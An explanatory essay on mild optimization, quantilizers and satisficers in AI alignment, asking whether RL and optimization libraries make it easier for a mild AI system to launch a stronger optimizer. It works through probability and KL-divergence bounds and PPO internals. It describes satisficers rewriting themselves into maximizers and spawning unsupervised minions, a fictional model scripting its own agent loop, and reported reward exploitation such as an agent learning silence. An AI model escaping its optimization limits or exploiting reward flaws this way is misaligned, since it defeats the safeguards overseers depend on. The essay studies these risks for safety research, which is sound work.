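# How off-the-shelf optimization tools lower the skill needed to launch a powerful optimizer

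## Mild optimizers and the worry that they start a stronger one

Mild optimization is a proposed safety property for AI systems. A mild optimizer pursues its objective only moderately hard and stops at a result that is good enough, while an ordinary optimizer would keep looking for a higher score. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have long known that the idea has a gap, because a system that is mild in its own choices might start a second system that isn't. Lack of skill has been one obstacle to this. Building a powerful optimizer used to take expert knowledge, and a system without that knowledge couldn't do it, even if doing so would have served its objective. Much of that knowledge now comes in free software libraries. If lack of skill is part of what keeps a system mild, access to these libraries may make it less likely to stay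 mild.

An optimizer is any process that searches for options scoring high on some objective, and launching one means setting it up and running it. Suppose someone asks an assistant for a cheap train ticket to a wedding. A maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected score, however extreme. If the score depends only on price, it books a 4 a.m. train with five changes when that is the cheapest option, and it forges a discount card if doing so would save another pound after accounting for the risk of a fine. A satisficer accepts any ticket below a set threshold, such as 60 pounds.

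A mild optimizer is a system designed to pursue its objective only moderately hard. The satisficer and the quantilizer are two attempts at such a design. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, written γ, which often covers the actions a human would plausibly take. It ranks these actions by how well they are expected to meet the objective, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. For the ticket, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could take a hundred ways in which ordinary travellers book, keep the ten with the lowest expected price, and pick one at random. Hardly any ordinary traveller forges a card, and this way of choosing can raise the share of forgers at most tenfold. At q = 1 the system imitates γ, and as q shrinks toward zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions γ contains.

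Mild optimizers are useful because people rarely manage to write down everything they care about, and a hard optimizer exploits what they leave out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, trained agents by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) on three simulated tasks with a flawed reward. The pinball agent learned to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it scored forever. On all three tasks, the optimizer did well on the stated reward but badly on the intended one, where the quantilizers beat it. Compared with plain imitation of human players, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better on one task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two.

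Taylor et al. (2016), in a survey of open problems in alignment, observed that many AI systems of the time were mild optimizers only because they lacked the resources and capabilities to be anything else, and that this gets harder to rely on as AI improves. Game developers weaken their programs on purpose, for instance by capping how many moves ahead a chess program searches, so that a human has a chance. The cap works as long as the program has no way to start an uncapped engine and copy its moves. Taylor et al. suggest that designers might tune a system's capabilities until it can reach only good-enough results, but they attach a similar condition, that the system has no tendency to modify itself or outsource its computation.

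### Why a satisficer may start a maximizer

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, gave the basic argument in a few lines. Take a satisficer whose utility U is the number of paperclips it makes and whose target is an expected utility of nine. It can stop once it is 90% sure of having made ten. Now compare two worlds, writing E for expected value:

E(U, given an agent that maximizes U) ≥ E(U, given an otherwise equivalent agent that satisfices U)

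The inequality holds because a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected U and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. (Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers.) Suppose a satisficer has a complicated strategy that would reach its target. It could instead turn itself into a maximizer and let the maximizer carry out the strategy. This is easier if the transformation is simple. Armstrong concluded that, without very well made rules against this move, people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

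The argument depends on skill in two places. The inequality compares otherwise equivalent agents, so it doesn't cover a badly built maximizer. The last step also requires the transformation to be simple. Armstrong took that for granted in a self-improving agent, but the transformation isn't simple for a system that can barely program. A good optimization library might make it simple.

In the comments under the post, one reader pointed out that a satisficer already over its threshold has no reason to change. That is correct, and it weakens the argument to the claim that becoming a maximizer is one acceptable act among many. A commenter called BruceyB then found a case in which it is the only acceptable act. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, joins a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and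 if she refuses those she gets ten. As a satisficer she will accept the nine, so her expectation before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, short of her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten, which raises her expectation to ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. She can therefore reach her target only by rewriting herself as a maximizer. A satisficer that fixed its whole strategy before the toss wouldn't need the rewrite, but it would then play the game exactly as a maximizer does.

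Another commenter blamed a bad definition and argued that the agent would have no drive to maximize if its utility function gave no value to paperclips beyond the ninth. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function. *Mild optimization*, a text written for Arbital, a wiki on mathematics and AI alignment, shows why a bounded utility function can still leave an agent with a reason to keep optimizing. Its example is an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. More pink cars add nothing, but the AI still prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance, and it can always use more effort and resources to raise that chance slightly.

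One commenter wrote that a satisficer need not change its own code, because an easy way to satisfice is often to build a "maximising resource-gathering minion". The minion may keep running unsupervised after the satisficer has what it needed. Starting another program is an ordinary ability, unlike self-modification, and software libraries are relevant to this version of the worry.

Alignment theorists describe the defect with two terms. A design is reflectively consistent if it can approve of building more systems like itself. Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, calls a design reflectively stable in some respect if it will build only successors that think the same way in that respect. A paperclip maximizer is stable because it builds only other paperclip maximizers, so a stable design isn't necessarily a good one. A satisficer is consistent but not stable. Arbital's *Other-izing* explains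 that a satisficer approves any policy with expected utility of at least θ, so it approves a maximizing version of itself if it expects that version to achieve at least θ. A later post, *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, argues that satisficers aren't even consistent, because in some situations, including Sally's, they prefer to stop being satisficers.

*Mild optimization* treats instability as the central problem of the field and illustrates it with human laziness. A clever enough person told to do a job without unreasonable effort will at some point build an AI to do it, because building the AI takes only a bounded amount of effort. Limiting a system's own effort therefore doesn't stop it from launching a stronger optimizer, and could even favour the launch. According to the text, designers don't want a system to treat such a launch as mild just because "becoming a maximizer isn't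 that hard" and would finish the job. For the related case of optimizers that arise as by-products, it sketches a remedy in which their optimizing power counts against the system that let them arise. A second system that was itself mild might be acceptable.

Preventing a mild optimizer from starting a stronger one requires a measure of optimizing power, and Taylor et al. noted in 2016 that nobody had a clear one. It also requires a definition of starting an optimizer, and the boundary is vague. Even a thermostat could count as an optimizer, since it holds part of the world to a target. In a program that ranks candidates, picking the top one is as easy as picking a random good one, and the code for the two may differ by a single line.

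### The quantilizer as an answer

*New paper*, a 2015 post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, announced Jessica Taylor's paper on quantilizers. The post accepts the objection that maximizing can be a very good way to satisfice, but argues that it isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If delegating to a maximizer is "bizarre" according to γ, the quantilizer's base distribution over actions, the quantilizer will avoid delegating, even though the maximizer would get the highest expected utility. *Mild optimization* gives the same reason for hope.

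Other theorists were less satisfied. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which covers agents that are part of the world they reason about, accepts that quantilizing makes extreme options improbable, but says a quantilizer has "no special reason" to preserve its way of choosing when it improves itself or builds new agents. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* gives a mathematical reason for a similar suspicion. For an agent with an ordinary utility function, a random mixture of options can be optimal only if every option in the mixture is optimal on its own. An agent that judges its own design by expected utility therefore gains nothing from the randomness that defines a quantilizer, and the pressure to drop that randomness grows as the agent gets smarter.

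These positions conflict less than they seem to. MIRI's reply depends on launches being rare in γ, not on the quantilizer preferring quantilizers. Whether launches are rare in γ depends on the people or the model that γ describes. With the wrong γ the protection vanishes, and MIRI's post also warns that the method depends strongly on how one specifies γ. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that satisficers, and quantilizers whose γ treats every option as equally likely, share a bias with maximizers. For most ways of reassigning the utilities among the outcomes, they lean toward whichever set of outcomes is larger. For other choices of γ, the paper offers only a conjecture.

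The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the word "bizarre", which describes human habits, and those can change. In 2015 hardly anyone would have trained a learning agent to run an errand. Importing a library and calling its training function is now routine for many programmers, and a γ drawn from their behaviour would reflect that.

### What a launch takes

"Becoming a maximizer isn't that hard" is an empirical claim, and it is too coarse to check as it stands. To launch an optimizer that achieves anything, a system needs six things:

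1. an objective, in a form that a machine can work on;
2. an evaluator, which is the test, simulator, game or grader that scores each candidate;
3. a search algorithm, which uses the scores so far to propose the next candidate;
4. computing power, enough to run the search for as long as it needs;
5. the ability to diagnose failures, which means noticing that the search has stalled or is exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, and working out why;
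6. a way to act on the result.

A library clearly supplies the third. Tools vary a good deal in how many of the others they supply. In any real case, the question is whether each of the six came from the AI system, the tool, or a human who set things up beforehand.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* is a piece of fiction about a language model that its builder has every reason to think harmless. The model has no memory and no goals of its own, and it can manage only about ten seconds' worth of connected human thought. The builder asks for a way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the builder asks for a better way, the model replies with a short shell script. The script prompts the same model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever code it returns.

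The prompt states the objective in a single sentence. The model serves as the search algorithm, the machine it runs on provides the computing power, and the script acts on the world directly by executing the code. There is no evaluator, since nothing in the script checks whether an idea produced any paperclips. The script also lacks any diagnosis, which it badly needs, because it calls the model by a program name that the model made up. As printed, it also misspells the variable that holds each idea, so the shell would pass along a blank every time without reporting an error.

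The builder in the story doesn't run the script, but the narrator describes what might have happened otherwise. The script might have crashed or sent out a flood of silly orders. In the worst version, the copies of the model write their own error handling, start recording one another's results in a database, and grow into a self-improving system that nobody designed. The crash and the catastrophe differ mostly in the second and fifth items on the list, which the copies supply for themselves in the worst version. The story proves nothing about real models, but it shows that a system doesn't need to want power to launch a powerful optimizer. It only needs a question to which "run an optimizer" is a good answer. The story also shows where such a launch is likely to fail.

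### Narrow optimizers and agents in the world

Most optimizers that people set up with downloadable tools are narrow and only search a bounded space, such as the moves of a game or the settings of a program. Theorists worry about an agent that acts freely in the world, sending messages and spending money, and can't undo what it has done.

*Selection vs Control*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, makes a closely related distinction. A selection process constructs a candidate, gets a score, and tries again. Bad candidates waste only computing time, and only the final output matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets one attempt, every correction matters, and the paths it didn't take can't be scored. The distinction is not always sharp. A chess program has a single game to play but searches through many possible moves before making each one, and the best way known to build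 a powerful controller is to put a search inside it.

Evidence about narrow optimizers therefore applies only partly to agents, and the six requirements help identify which part. Knowing how to pick a search algorithm, rent computing power and write an objective as code is useful for both. The evaluator is harder to provide for an agent, because a program can play a million games overnight, but no one can rerun the same day a million times to see which plan yields the most paperclips. A simulator fills some of the gap. In the essay's example, a selection process produces a neural network that controls a robot inside a physics simulation, where trials take few resources. How well the controller then works outside depends on how faithful the simulation was, which no search library can guarantee. Diagnosis is also harder, because a failed trial in the world has consequences and may not be repeatable.

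A narrow optimizer can also produce the other kind without anyone intending it. *Embedded Agency* points out that it is easier to write a program that finds a good machine translation system than to write the translation system directly. Search can substitute for understanding, so packaged search is valuable to a system that lacks it. But if the problem is rich enough and the search strong enough, the result may itself be an optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) calls such a result a mesa-optimizer and warns that safety properties of the original search's objective may not transfer to it. A system with little skill of its own would be poorly equipped to notice this. The danger comes from large searches over large neural networks, and a sweep over twenty learning rates for a small classifier will not produce an agent.

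## How a library changes the odds that a quantilizer launches an optimizer

MIRI answered the worry about delegation by saying that a quantilizer avoids launching a maximizer if doing so is bizarre under γ. A short inequality shows how bizarre it has to be, and a software library can change the inequality's inputs.

### The ceiling on a launch

The tenfold limit on card forgers at q = 0.1 is one case of a general rule. The actions a quantilizer keeps have a combined base probability of q, and their new probabilities have to add up to 1, so it divides each base probability by q. An action at the cut-off may get less than that, because only part of its probability may fit, and an action below the cut-off gets nothing. Hence, for any action a,

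P(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Carey proves this as a lemma. Adding up the inequalities for the many ways to launch an optimizer gives the same bound for all of them together. If launches make up a share p of the behaviour in γ, the quantilizer launches an optimizer with probability at most p/q.

This is an upper bound, which the quantilizer reaches only if all the launches in γ rank in the top fraction by expected utility. In the train ticket example, training a learning agent takes hours and saves little over checking two websites, so a utility function that counts time would rank it low. A launch below the cut-off has probability zero, however common it is in γ. For a task such as getting the best possible score on a benchmark, launches could fill the whole top fraction.

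Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that launching an optimizer takes n steps, that a person drawn from γ gets each step right independently with probability 0.5, and that q is 0.01. Suppose also, for now, that everyone in γ tries. Someone who has to write the learning algorithm and everything around it might face 40 steps. The base probability of a working launch is then 0.5^40, or about 9 in 10 trillion, and dividing by q caps the quantilizer's probability at about 9 in 100 billion. With a library that handles most of the steps, 5 might remain. The base probability rises to 0.031, and dividing by q gives 3.1, which rules nothing out because no probability can exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only when at least seven steps remain.

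Most people don't try, of course, and the base probability has to include the chance that they do:

| Share of γ that tries | Ceiling with 40 steps | Ceiling with 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9 in 100 billion | no limit |
| 1 in 10 | 9 in a trillion | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 in 100 trillion | 0.3% |

A library therefore raises the odds in two ways. It makes an attempt to launch an optimizer more likely to succeed, and over the years it makes such attempts more common. The first effect is much larger in this example, since going from 40 steps to 5 multiplies the base probability by 34 billion. After that, all the protection left in the right-hand column comes from people not trying, and the second effect erodes it.

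The 40-step figure also depends heavily on the chance of getting each step right. If that chance is 0.9, the base probability of 40 correct steps is 0.015, which is above q, and the bound excludes nothing even without a library. Retrying also raises the ceiling. Three attempts at each step raise its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.875, and the 40-step ceiling goes from 9 in 100 billion to 48% if everyone tries. Retrying helps only someone who notices the mistake, so clear error messages can raise the odds of a launch as much as ready-made algorithms can. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), which announces a new version of the TRL library for post-training language models, includes a plan for such warnings. One would tell the user that the reward has stopped distinguishing between outputs and suggest revising it. The developers want beginners to be able to act on these warnings and AI agents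 to be able to parse them.

Success rates also affect the ranking. A quantilizer that can't predict which scripts will work has to rank all attempts by their average result. When nearly every attempt fails, that average is poor and the attempts fall below the cut-off. A library that makes one attempt in thirty work could raise them all above the cut-off if a working script produces a good enough result. A quantilizer that can predict which scripts will work can rank those few at the top even when most attempts fail.

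A more serious gap is that the ceiling applies to a plan the quantilizer draws all at once, while agents usually act one step at a time. If the quantilizer makes a separate draw at each step, each draw can make an action up to 100 times as likely as it was in γ. A step that people get right half the time can become certain, and so can a chain of 40 such steps. MIRI warned that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. In a simple example, a player names a number between 0 and 1 in each of two games and receives that much utility, and γ makes all numbers equally likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.125 that chooses both numbers together can raise the expected harm at most eightfold. If it quantilizes each game separately, it always picks from the top eighth in both, and if all the harm comes from such pairs, the expected harm rises 64-fold.

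In one hypothetical example, a trading program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and both choices are equally likely under the base distribution γ. Another computer records the decisions as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the file as a program. No single trade is unusual, but some sequence of trades encodes a dangerous AI, which the second computer would launch. Nobody expects a quantilizer to produce that sequence by choosing each trade independently. The example shows only that limiting each step does not usefully limit the steps' combined effect.

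### Where launching is part of the job

The share of people who try to launch an optimizer depends on the task. An assistant that books travel imitates people who hardly ever train anything, while one that does machine learning imitates people who routinely start training runs and parameter searches, so the share that tries may be close to 1. Hugging Face counted 3 million downloads of TRL a month in March 2026. For Optuna, a library that searches for good hyperparameters, pepy.tech's *optuna* page showed 17.2 million downloads over 30 days in mid-May 2026. These figures don't count people, since automated test systems download the same package repeatedly, but they are still good evidence that calling an optimizer is normal in software work.

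Almost all of these launches are narrow and harmless, so the p that matters for safety is much smaller than the share of all launches. But a harmful launch may share most of its steps with a harmless one. Both import the same library and call the same training function, and they differ in the objective, the computing power, or what the trained system may do afterwards. Suppose a harmful launch differs from a routine one in two choices, which people make independently 5% of the time each. Then 0.25% of launches are harmful, and if everyone in γ launches something, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 25% chance of a harmful launch. Before the library existed, a harmful launch would also have required 40 difficult steps.

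### The price in nats

Developers don't train today's language models as quantilizers. The closest common practice is to penalize a model for moving away from its base model, measured by KL divergence. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, work with the standard form, in which training looks for the policy μ that maximizes

E[reward under μ] − (1/β) KL(μ ‖ π)

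Here π is the base model and β is the optimization pressure. The solution multiplies the base probability of each output by e raised to β times its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

A distribution that makes a launch certain has the smallest KL divergence from the base distribution when it keeps only the outputs that launch an optimizer and scales up their probabilities in proportion. If their combined base probability is p, each probability grows by a factor of 1/p, and the KL divergence is ln(1/p) nats. In the example where everyone tries, that is 27.7 nats for 40 steps and 3.5 for 5. If only one person in a thousand tries, both figures rise by 6.9 nats.

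With a penalty of this form, a launch becomes more likely than not roughly when β times its advantage in reward exceeds its negative log-probability under the base distribution. Dandapanthula and colleagues study a toy case with the same structure. The base model produces bad outputs with a small probability ε, and the automatic judge that supplies the reward overrates them by a fixed margin. The judge's average error on typical outputs is tiny because bad outputs are so rare. But as β grows, the trained model concentrates on the bad outputs.

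A KL limit is also much weaker than the quantilizer's ceiling when the action is rare. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence from γ of at most ln(100), or 4.6 nats. Because KL divergence is an average, another system can stay within the same limit while making a rare action far more likely than the quantilizer could. Making the 40-step launch certain would take 27.7 nats, but a system could make it happen 18% of the time with only about 4.6. The quantilizer's ceiling for the same launch was 9 in 100 billion.

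Some training doesn't penalize a model for moving away from the base model. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the trainer for GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method for language models, omits this penalty, the KL term, by default. The documentation cites several studies that found the term inessential and describes omitting it as common practice. The rarity of working launches still gives some protection, because training starts from the base model and can reinforce only what the model happens to try. That protection shrinks once a library makes the model occasionally try a launch that works.

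### Strategies that fit in a few bits

One critic of quantilizers argued that a quantilizer does about as well as a perfect optimizer limited to strategies it can write down in log2(1/q) bits, which is about 6.6 bits for q = 0.01.

If γ generates strategies from random bits, it has a probability of about 2^−n of producing the best strategy that fits in n bits. A quantilizer whose q is no larger than that picks a strategy at least as good, so it does no worse than an optimizer limited to n bits. Conversely, if a fixed pseudo-random generator lists strategies as γ would draw them, one from the top fraction q should appear within the first few multiples of 1/q entries. Its position in the list takes about log2(1/q) bits to write down, plus a constant for the generator, so an optimizer with that many bits can specify it. From this, the critic concluded that quantilizing is just another way of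 restricting an AI's output, which MIRI's researchers had already found unsatisfactory.

This result depends heavily on its assumptions. The equivalence holds only up to a constant number of added bits. If the whole allowance is 6.6 bits, a constant of 20 would far exceed it, since 20 bits correspond to a factor of about a million in q. The space of strategies must also be rich enough to contain plans like "walk to a computer and run this program". Finally, γ must give higher probability to strategies with shorter descriptions, which is not how people behave. A γ based on human behaviour gives a random six-character string almost no chance, even though it is short.

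The idea can be restated in a form that suits human behaviour better. In the most efficient code for γ, an action with base probability p takes log2(1/p) bits, so common actions have short codes. The 5-step launch takes 5 bits, which is within the 6.6-bit limit, and the 40-step launch takes 40, which isn't. This is the earlier bound expressed in bits, but it shows why a library matters so much. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* gives a script of about a dozen lines that trains a small language model by reinforcement learning, and a one-line command that starts it. The run takes about a day on eight graphics processors. The command is 31 characters long, or 248 bits at eight bits per character, but it carries far less information when typed by somebody who uses it every week. That person doesn't have to supply any of the work that went into the library. Limiting how much a system may write, or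 how surprising its writing may be, is therefore a poor way to limit how much optimization it can start.

### When the base policy is a model of people

So far, γ has been the distribution of what people actually do. In practice nobody has that distribution, so developers use a model trained to predict it. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this substitution can make a KL limit ineffective.

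Part of the problem follows from how divergence is defined. Suppose the trusted people never take some action, the model of them gives it a probability of one in a thousand, and the trained agent takes it equally often. The agent's divergence from the model is zero, but its divergence from the people is infinite. Prediction training pushes the model to give some probability to whatever people do, but doesn't reliably push it to rule out what they never do.

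The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and gives shorter programs more weight. Let U be the agent's utility function and E an event that has never happened before. When E occurs, there is a policy whose value comes as close as one likes to the best achievable, and whose KL divergence from the imitator is below a multiple of

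d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)

K is the length of the shortest program that describes something. The last term describes a single number, the target value v times the probability ξ that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements.

In the proof, the weakness arises because every hypothesis about how people behave has a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and predicts the pursuit of U from then on. The twin is only slightly longer, so the imitator initially gives it only somewhat less weight. Since E has never happened, past data can't separate the two. The imitator therefore has to keep some probability on a sudden switch to optimizing, which an agent trained for reward can exploit. More training data helps only by using up simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that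 this happens extremely slowly.

For launches, this sets a lower bound on p that doesn't depend on how often people launch optimizers. A library could raise that bound, because the theorem's penalty for switching includes the length of a search procedure, which is short in a language where search is one function call. This extrapolates from an idealized imitator, but it fits what one would expect of a real model trained on a lot of code that imports such libraries.

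Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified base model played the student. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, and that score was the agent's reward. The researchers capped the agent's total KL divergence from the base model at either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, which was 256 tokens (word fragments) long.

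When allowed a divergence of 20 nats from the base model, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and empty turns are so short that many fit into one conversation. The first few silences used up much of the allowed divergence. After that, the base model also assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, which compared pairs of transcripts, rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of cases and above the 10-nat agent's in 85%. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the base model produces about once in 22,000 conversations, but the researchers doubt that even one human teacher in 22,000 would answer a student with repeated silence.

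The experiment supports only part of the theory. In the theorem, the agent's policy is simple because it is close to optimal, while silence is a simple behaviour anyway. The result was also bad teaching rather than a catastrophe. But the experiment does show, in a real model, that an agent can use part of its budget once to switch to a new behaviour and then continue it with little further use. A launch would work the same way. With the invented numbers, a 5-step launch that one person in a thousand attempts uses 10.4 nats, which is slightly over the smaller budget and well within the larger one. Sustaining a launch may use even less of the budget than sustaining silence, because the second system's actions aren't the agent's own outputs and don't count against it.

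As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and asks a human for help with the remaining probability. If one of those hypotheses correctly describes the demonstrators, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the demonstrators themselves. Nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently. It would protect only against actions the demonstrators never take, so if they launch optimizers every day, the imitator would learn to do so too.

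### If the base distribution is known to be safe

Defenders of quantilizers have a reply to this counting of steps. If we know that acting as γ does causes little expected harm of the kind the utility function leaves out, then harmful launches must already be rare in γ, or they would have raised the average. This holds whether they are rare because they are hard or because people choose not to attempt them.

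If the average cost under the base distribution γ is at most k and a harmful launch costs C, a harmful launch has probability at most k/C under γ. A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of γ makes a harmful launch with probability at most k/(qC), and its total expected cost is at most k/q. With k = 1, C = 1,000,000 and q = 0.01, the probability of a harmful launch is at most one in a million under γ and one in 10,000 for the quantilizer. The bound holds for every non-negative cost function that meets the limit k, including one that assigns cost only to launching a second system.

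A new library can make the premise of a low average cost false without changing the formula or the quantilizer. The obvious way is by changing γ. Programmers' habits change quickly. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) reports more than 3 million installs a day of Transformers, a library for running and training language models, up from 20,000 a day five years earlier. A safety estimate from the earlier period would be based on people who behaved differently.

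An action's cost can also rise while γ stays the same. Someone who types the same training command after an upgrade may start a stronger algorithm. Hugging Face acknowledges that a renamed argument or a changed default in TRL immediately affects other projects that build on it. The value of k for last year's version is therefore a poor guide to the value for this year's.

Testers also have to find out what k is. To be 95% confident that harmful launches are no more common than one in a million, they need about 3 million samples from γ without a single harmful launch, and they have to be able to recognize one. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that, in a toy case, finding rare errors by labelling typical outputs takes on the order of 1/ε times as many labels as their own method, which deliberately samples outputs that a trained model might come to favour. In experiments on clinical notes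 and on flattery, the trained model still exploited the judge's errors after the judge was corrected with typical samples, but correcting it with the targeted samples reduced the problem. For launches, this suggests that testers should look at what an optimizer would pick from γ, because they would learn much less from watching ordinary behaviour. But γ also covers behaviour in the real world, where testers can't try out the most dangerous options just to learn how much harm they would do.

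A further difficulty is that people accept routine launches because the benefits outweigh the harms, whereas the reply needs the harm itself to be small. The quantilizer may multiply the harm by up to 1/q and lose the benefit if its utility function doesn't count it. Carey's version of the guarantee quantifies this. If the part of the reward that the designers left out averages at least −k under γ and never exceeds c, then with q = 0.01 the expected total reward is guaranteed only to be at least the expected stated reward minus 100k and minus another 99c. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, there is no guarantee. In machine-learning research, where launches are most common, c is large because one run in a thousand may be worth more than all the others.

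The reply therefore works for a fixed γ and set of tools and a measured k, and someone has to measure k again whenever the tools change. Designers could instead build γ from the actions of people who do the task without starting any optimizer. This would barely limit an assistant that books trains, but an assistant for machine-learning work could no longer do most of its job.

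## Reinforcement-learning libraries and the reward they leave to the user

The 40-step and 5-step launches in the previous section were invented. Reinforcement learning offers a real case. Researchers have catalogued what a programmer must get right to write one popular algorithm by hand, and a free library now runs that algorithm from a three-line script.

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state at each step, takes an action, and receives the next state and a number called the reward. Its policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. Training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, usually counting later rewards slightly less than earlier ones.

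CartPole, a standard exercise for beginners, is a simulated cart with a pole standing on it. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast the pole is tipping. The two actions push the cart left or right, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. One attempt, called an episode, ends when the pole falls or after 500 steps. The program that simulates the cart and calculates the reward is called the environment. It contains no instructions for balancing a pole, so the agent has to learn by trial and error.

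### Inside a three-line script

Stable-Baselines3 is a free Python library of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The script below trains an agent on CartPole with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm from OpenAI.

```
from stable_baselines3 import PPO
model = PPO("MlpPolicy", "CartPole-v1")
model.learn(total_timesteps=10_000)
```

Of the three lines here, the first loads the algorithm, the second creates a small neural network as the policy and connects it to the game, and the third trains the network. Stable-Baselines3's *Getting Started* has a two-line version for another algorithm.

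By default, PPO in Stable-Baselines3 (*Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*) starts training by running the current policy for 2,048 steps and storing every state, action and reward. A value function, V, predicts the future reward from each state.

PPO then estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than the policy's average choice in that state. This difference is the action's advantage. The estimate starts from the errors in V's predictions:

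δ(t) = r(t) + 0.99·V(t+1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, V(t) is the prediction for the state at that step, and 0.99 is the discount on later rewards. If V predicts 20 now and 21 after the action, and the action earned 1, the error is 1 + 0.99 × 21 − 20 = 1.79. The action did better than V expected. An action's effects can take a while to show, so the advantage also includes later errors, with shrinking weights:

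A(t) = δ(t) + 0.94·δ(t+1) + 0.94²·δ(t+2) + …

Next, PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Let ρ be an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed maximizing the average of

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

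where clip replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest end of it, and ε is usually 0.2. Suppose an action had a 50% chance and a positive advantage. Raising its chance to 60% increases the objective, but raising it further gains nothing. If the advantage is negative, the gain from lowering the chance stops at 40%. When an earlier update has pushed the probability in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the incentive to correct the mistake remains. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

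Each update uses 64 of the stored steps, and the library goes through all 2,048 of them ten times, which makes 320 updates. It then discards the data and plays another 2,048 steps. Because the library always finishes a round, the script plays 10,240 steps in five rounds and makes 1,600 updates.

Clipping makes the search steadier but doesn't limit how far the policy can move over a full run, because each round's limit is relative to the previous round's policy. The changes compound, so an action with a 1% chance can pass 90% after 25 rounds even if no round exceeds the limit. A run of a million steps has 489 rounds. The objective also doesn't tie the final policy to what a human would do, or stop training once a result is good enough.

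Without a library, the user had to write all of this, and each part has a well-known way of going wrong:

| Part | Default in Stable-Baselines3 | Common mistake in hand-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting experience | 2,048 steps per round, continuing across episodes | Learning only from whole episodes, which can fill the memory in long games |
| Estimating advantages | Later errors count 0.94 times as much per step | Treating a time limit as if the task had really ended |
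| Clipped objective | ε = 0.2 | Combining arrays of the wrong shape, which gives wrong numbers and no error message |
| Repeated updates | Ten shuffled passes in batches of 64 | Drawing batches at random, so that some data goes unused |

The amount of code was never the main obstacle to using proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) includes a complete version for simple tasks in 322 lines, built on a standard neural-network library.

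### Why hand-written versions failed

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, documented how unreliable such code was. They ran TRPO, PPO's more complicated predecessor, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance events in a run. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the two learning curves were statistically different. A programmer who changed a line of code and saw the score rise could easily have mistaken chance for an improvement.

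The choice of code mattered even more. With the same network size on the same task, three public versions of TRPO scored 1,939 (the original code), 834 and 205 (OpenAI's). Settings also interacted in ways that are hard to guess. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, PPO scored 2,790 with a small policy network and 61 with a larger one. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the larger network needed other settings changed to match.

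In *Implementation Matters in Deep RL*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of PPO's advantage over TRPO to details that appeared only in the code or that papers mentioned in passing. Someone who implemented the clipped objective perfectly from the original paper could therefore miss most of that advantage. According to the Stable-Baselines3 documentation, its PPO contains several modifications that OpenAI never documented.

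The ICLR Blog Track post collected these details from the history of OpenAI's code. Reported Breakout scores for different versions of that code were 275, 114 and 409. The post lists 13 core details, plus 9 for Atari games, 9 for robots, 5 for networks with memory, and 1 for actions that combine several choices.

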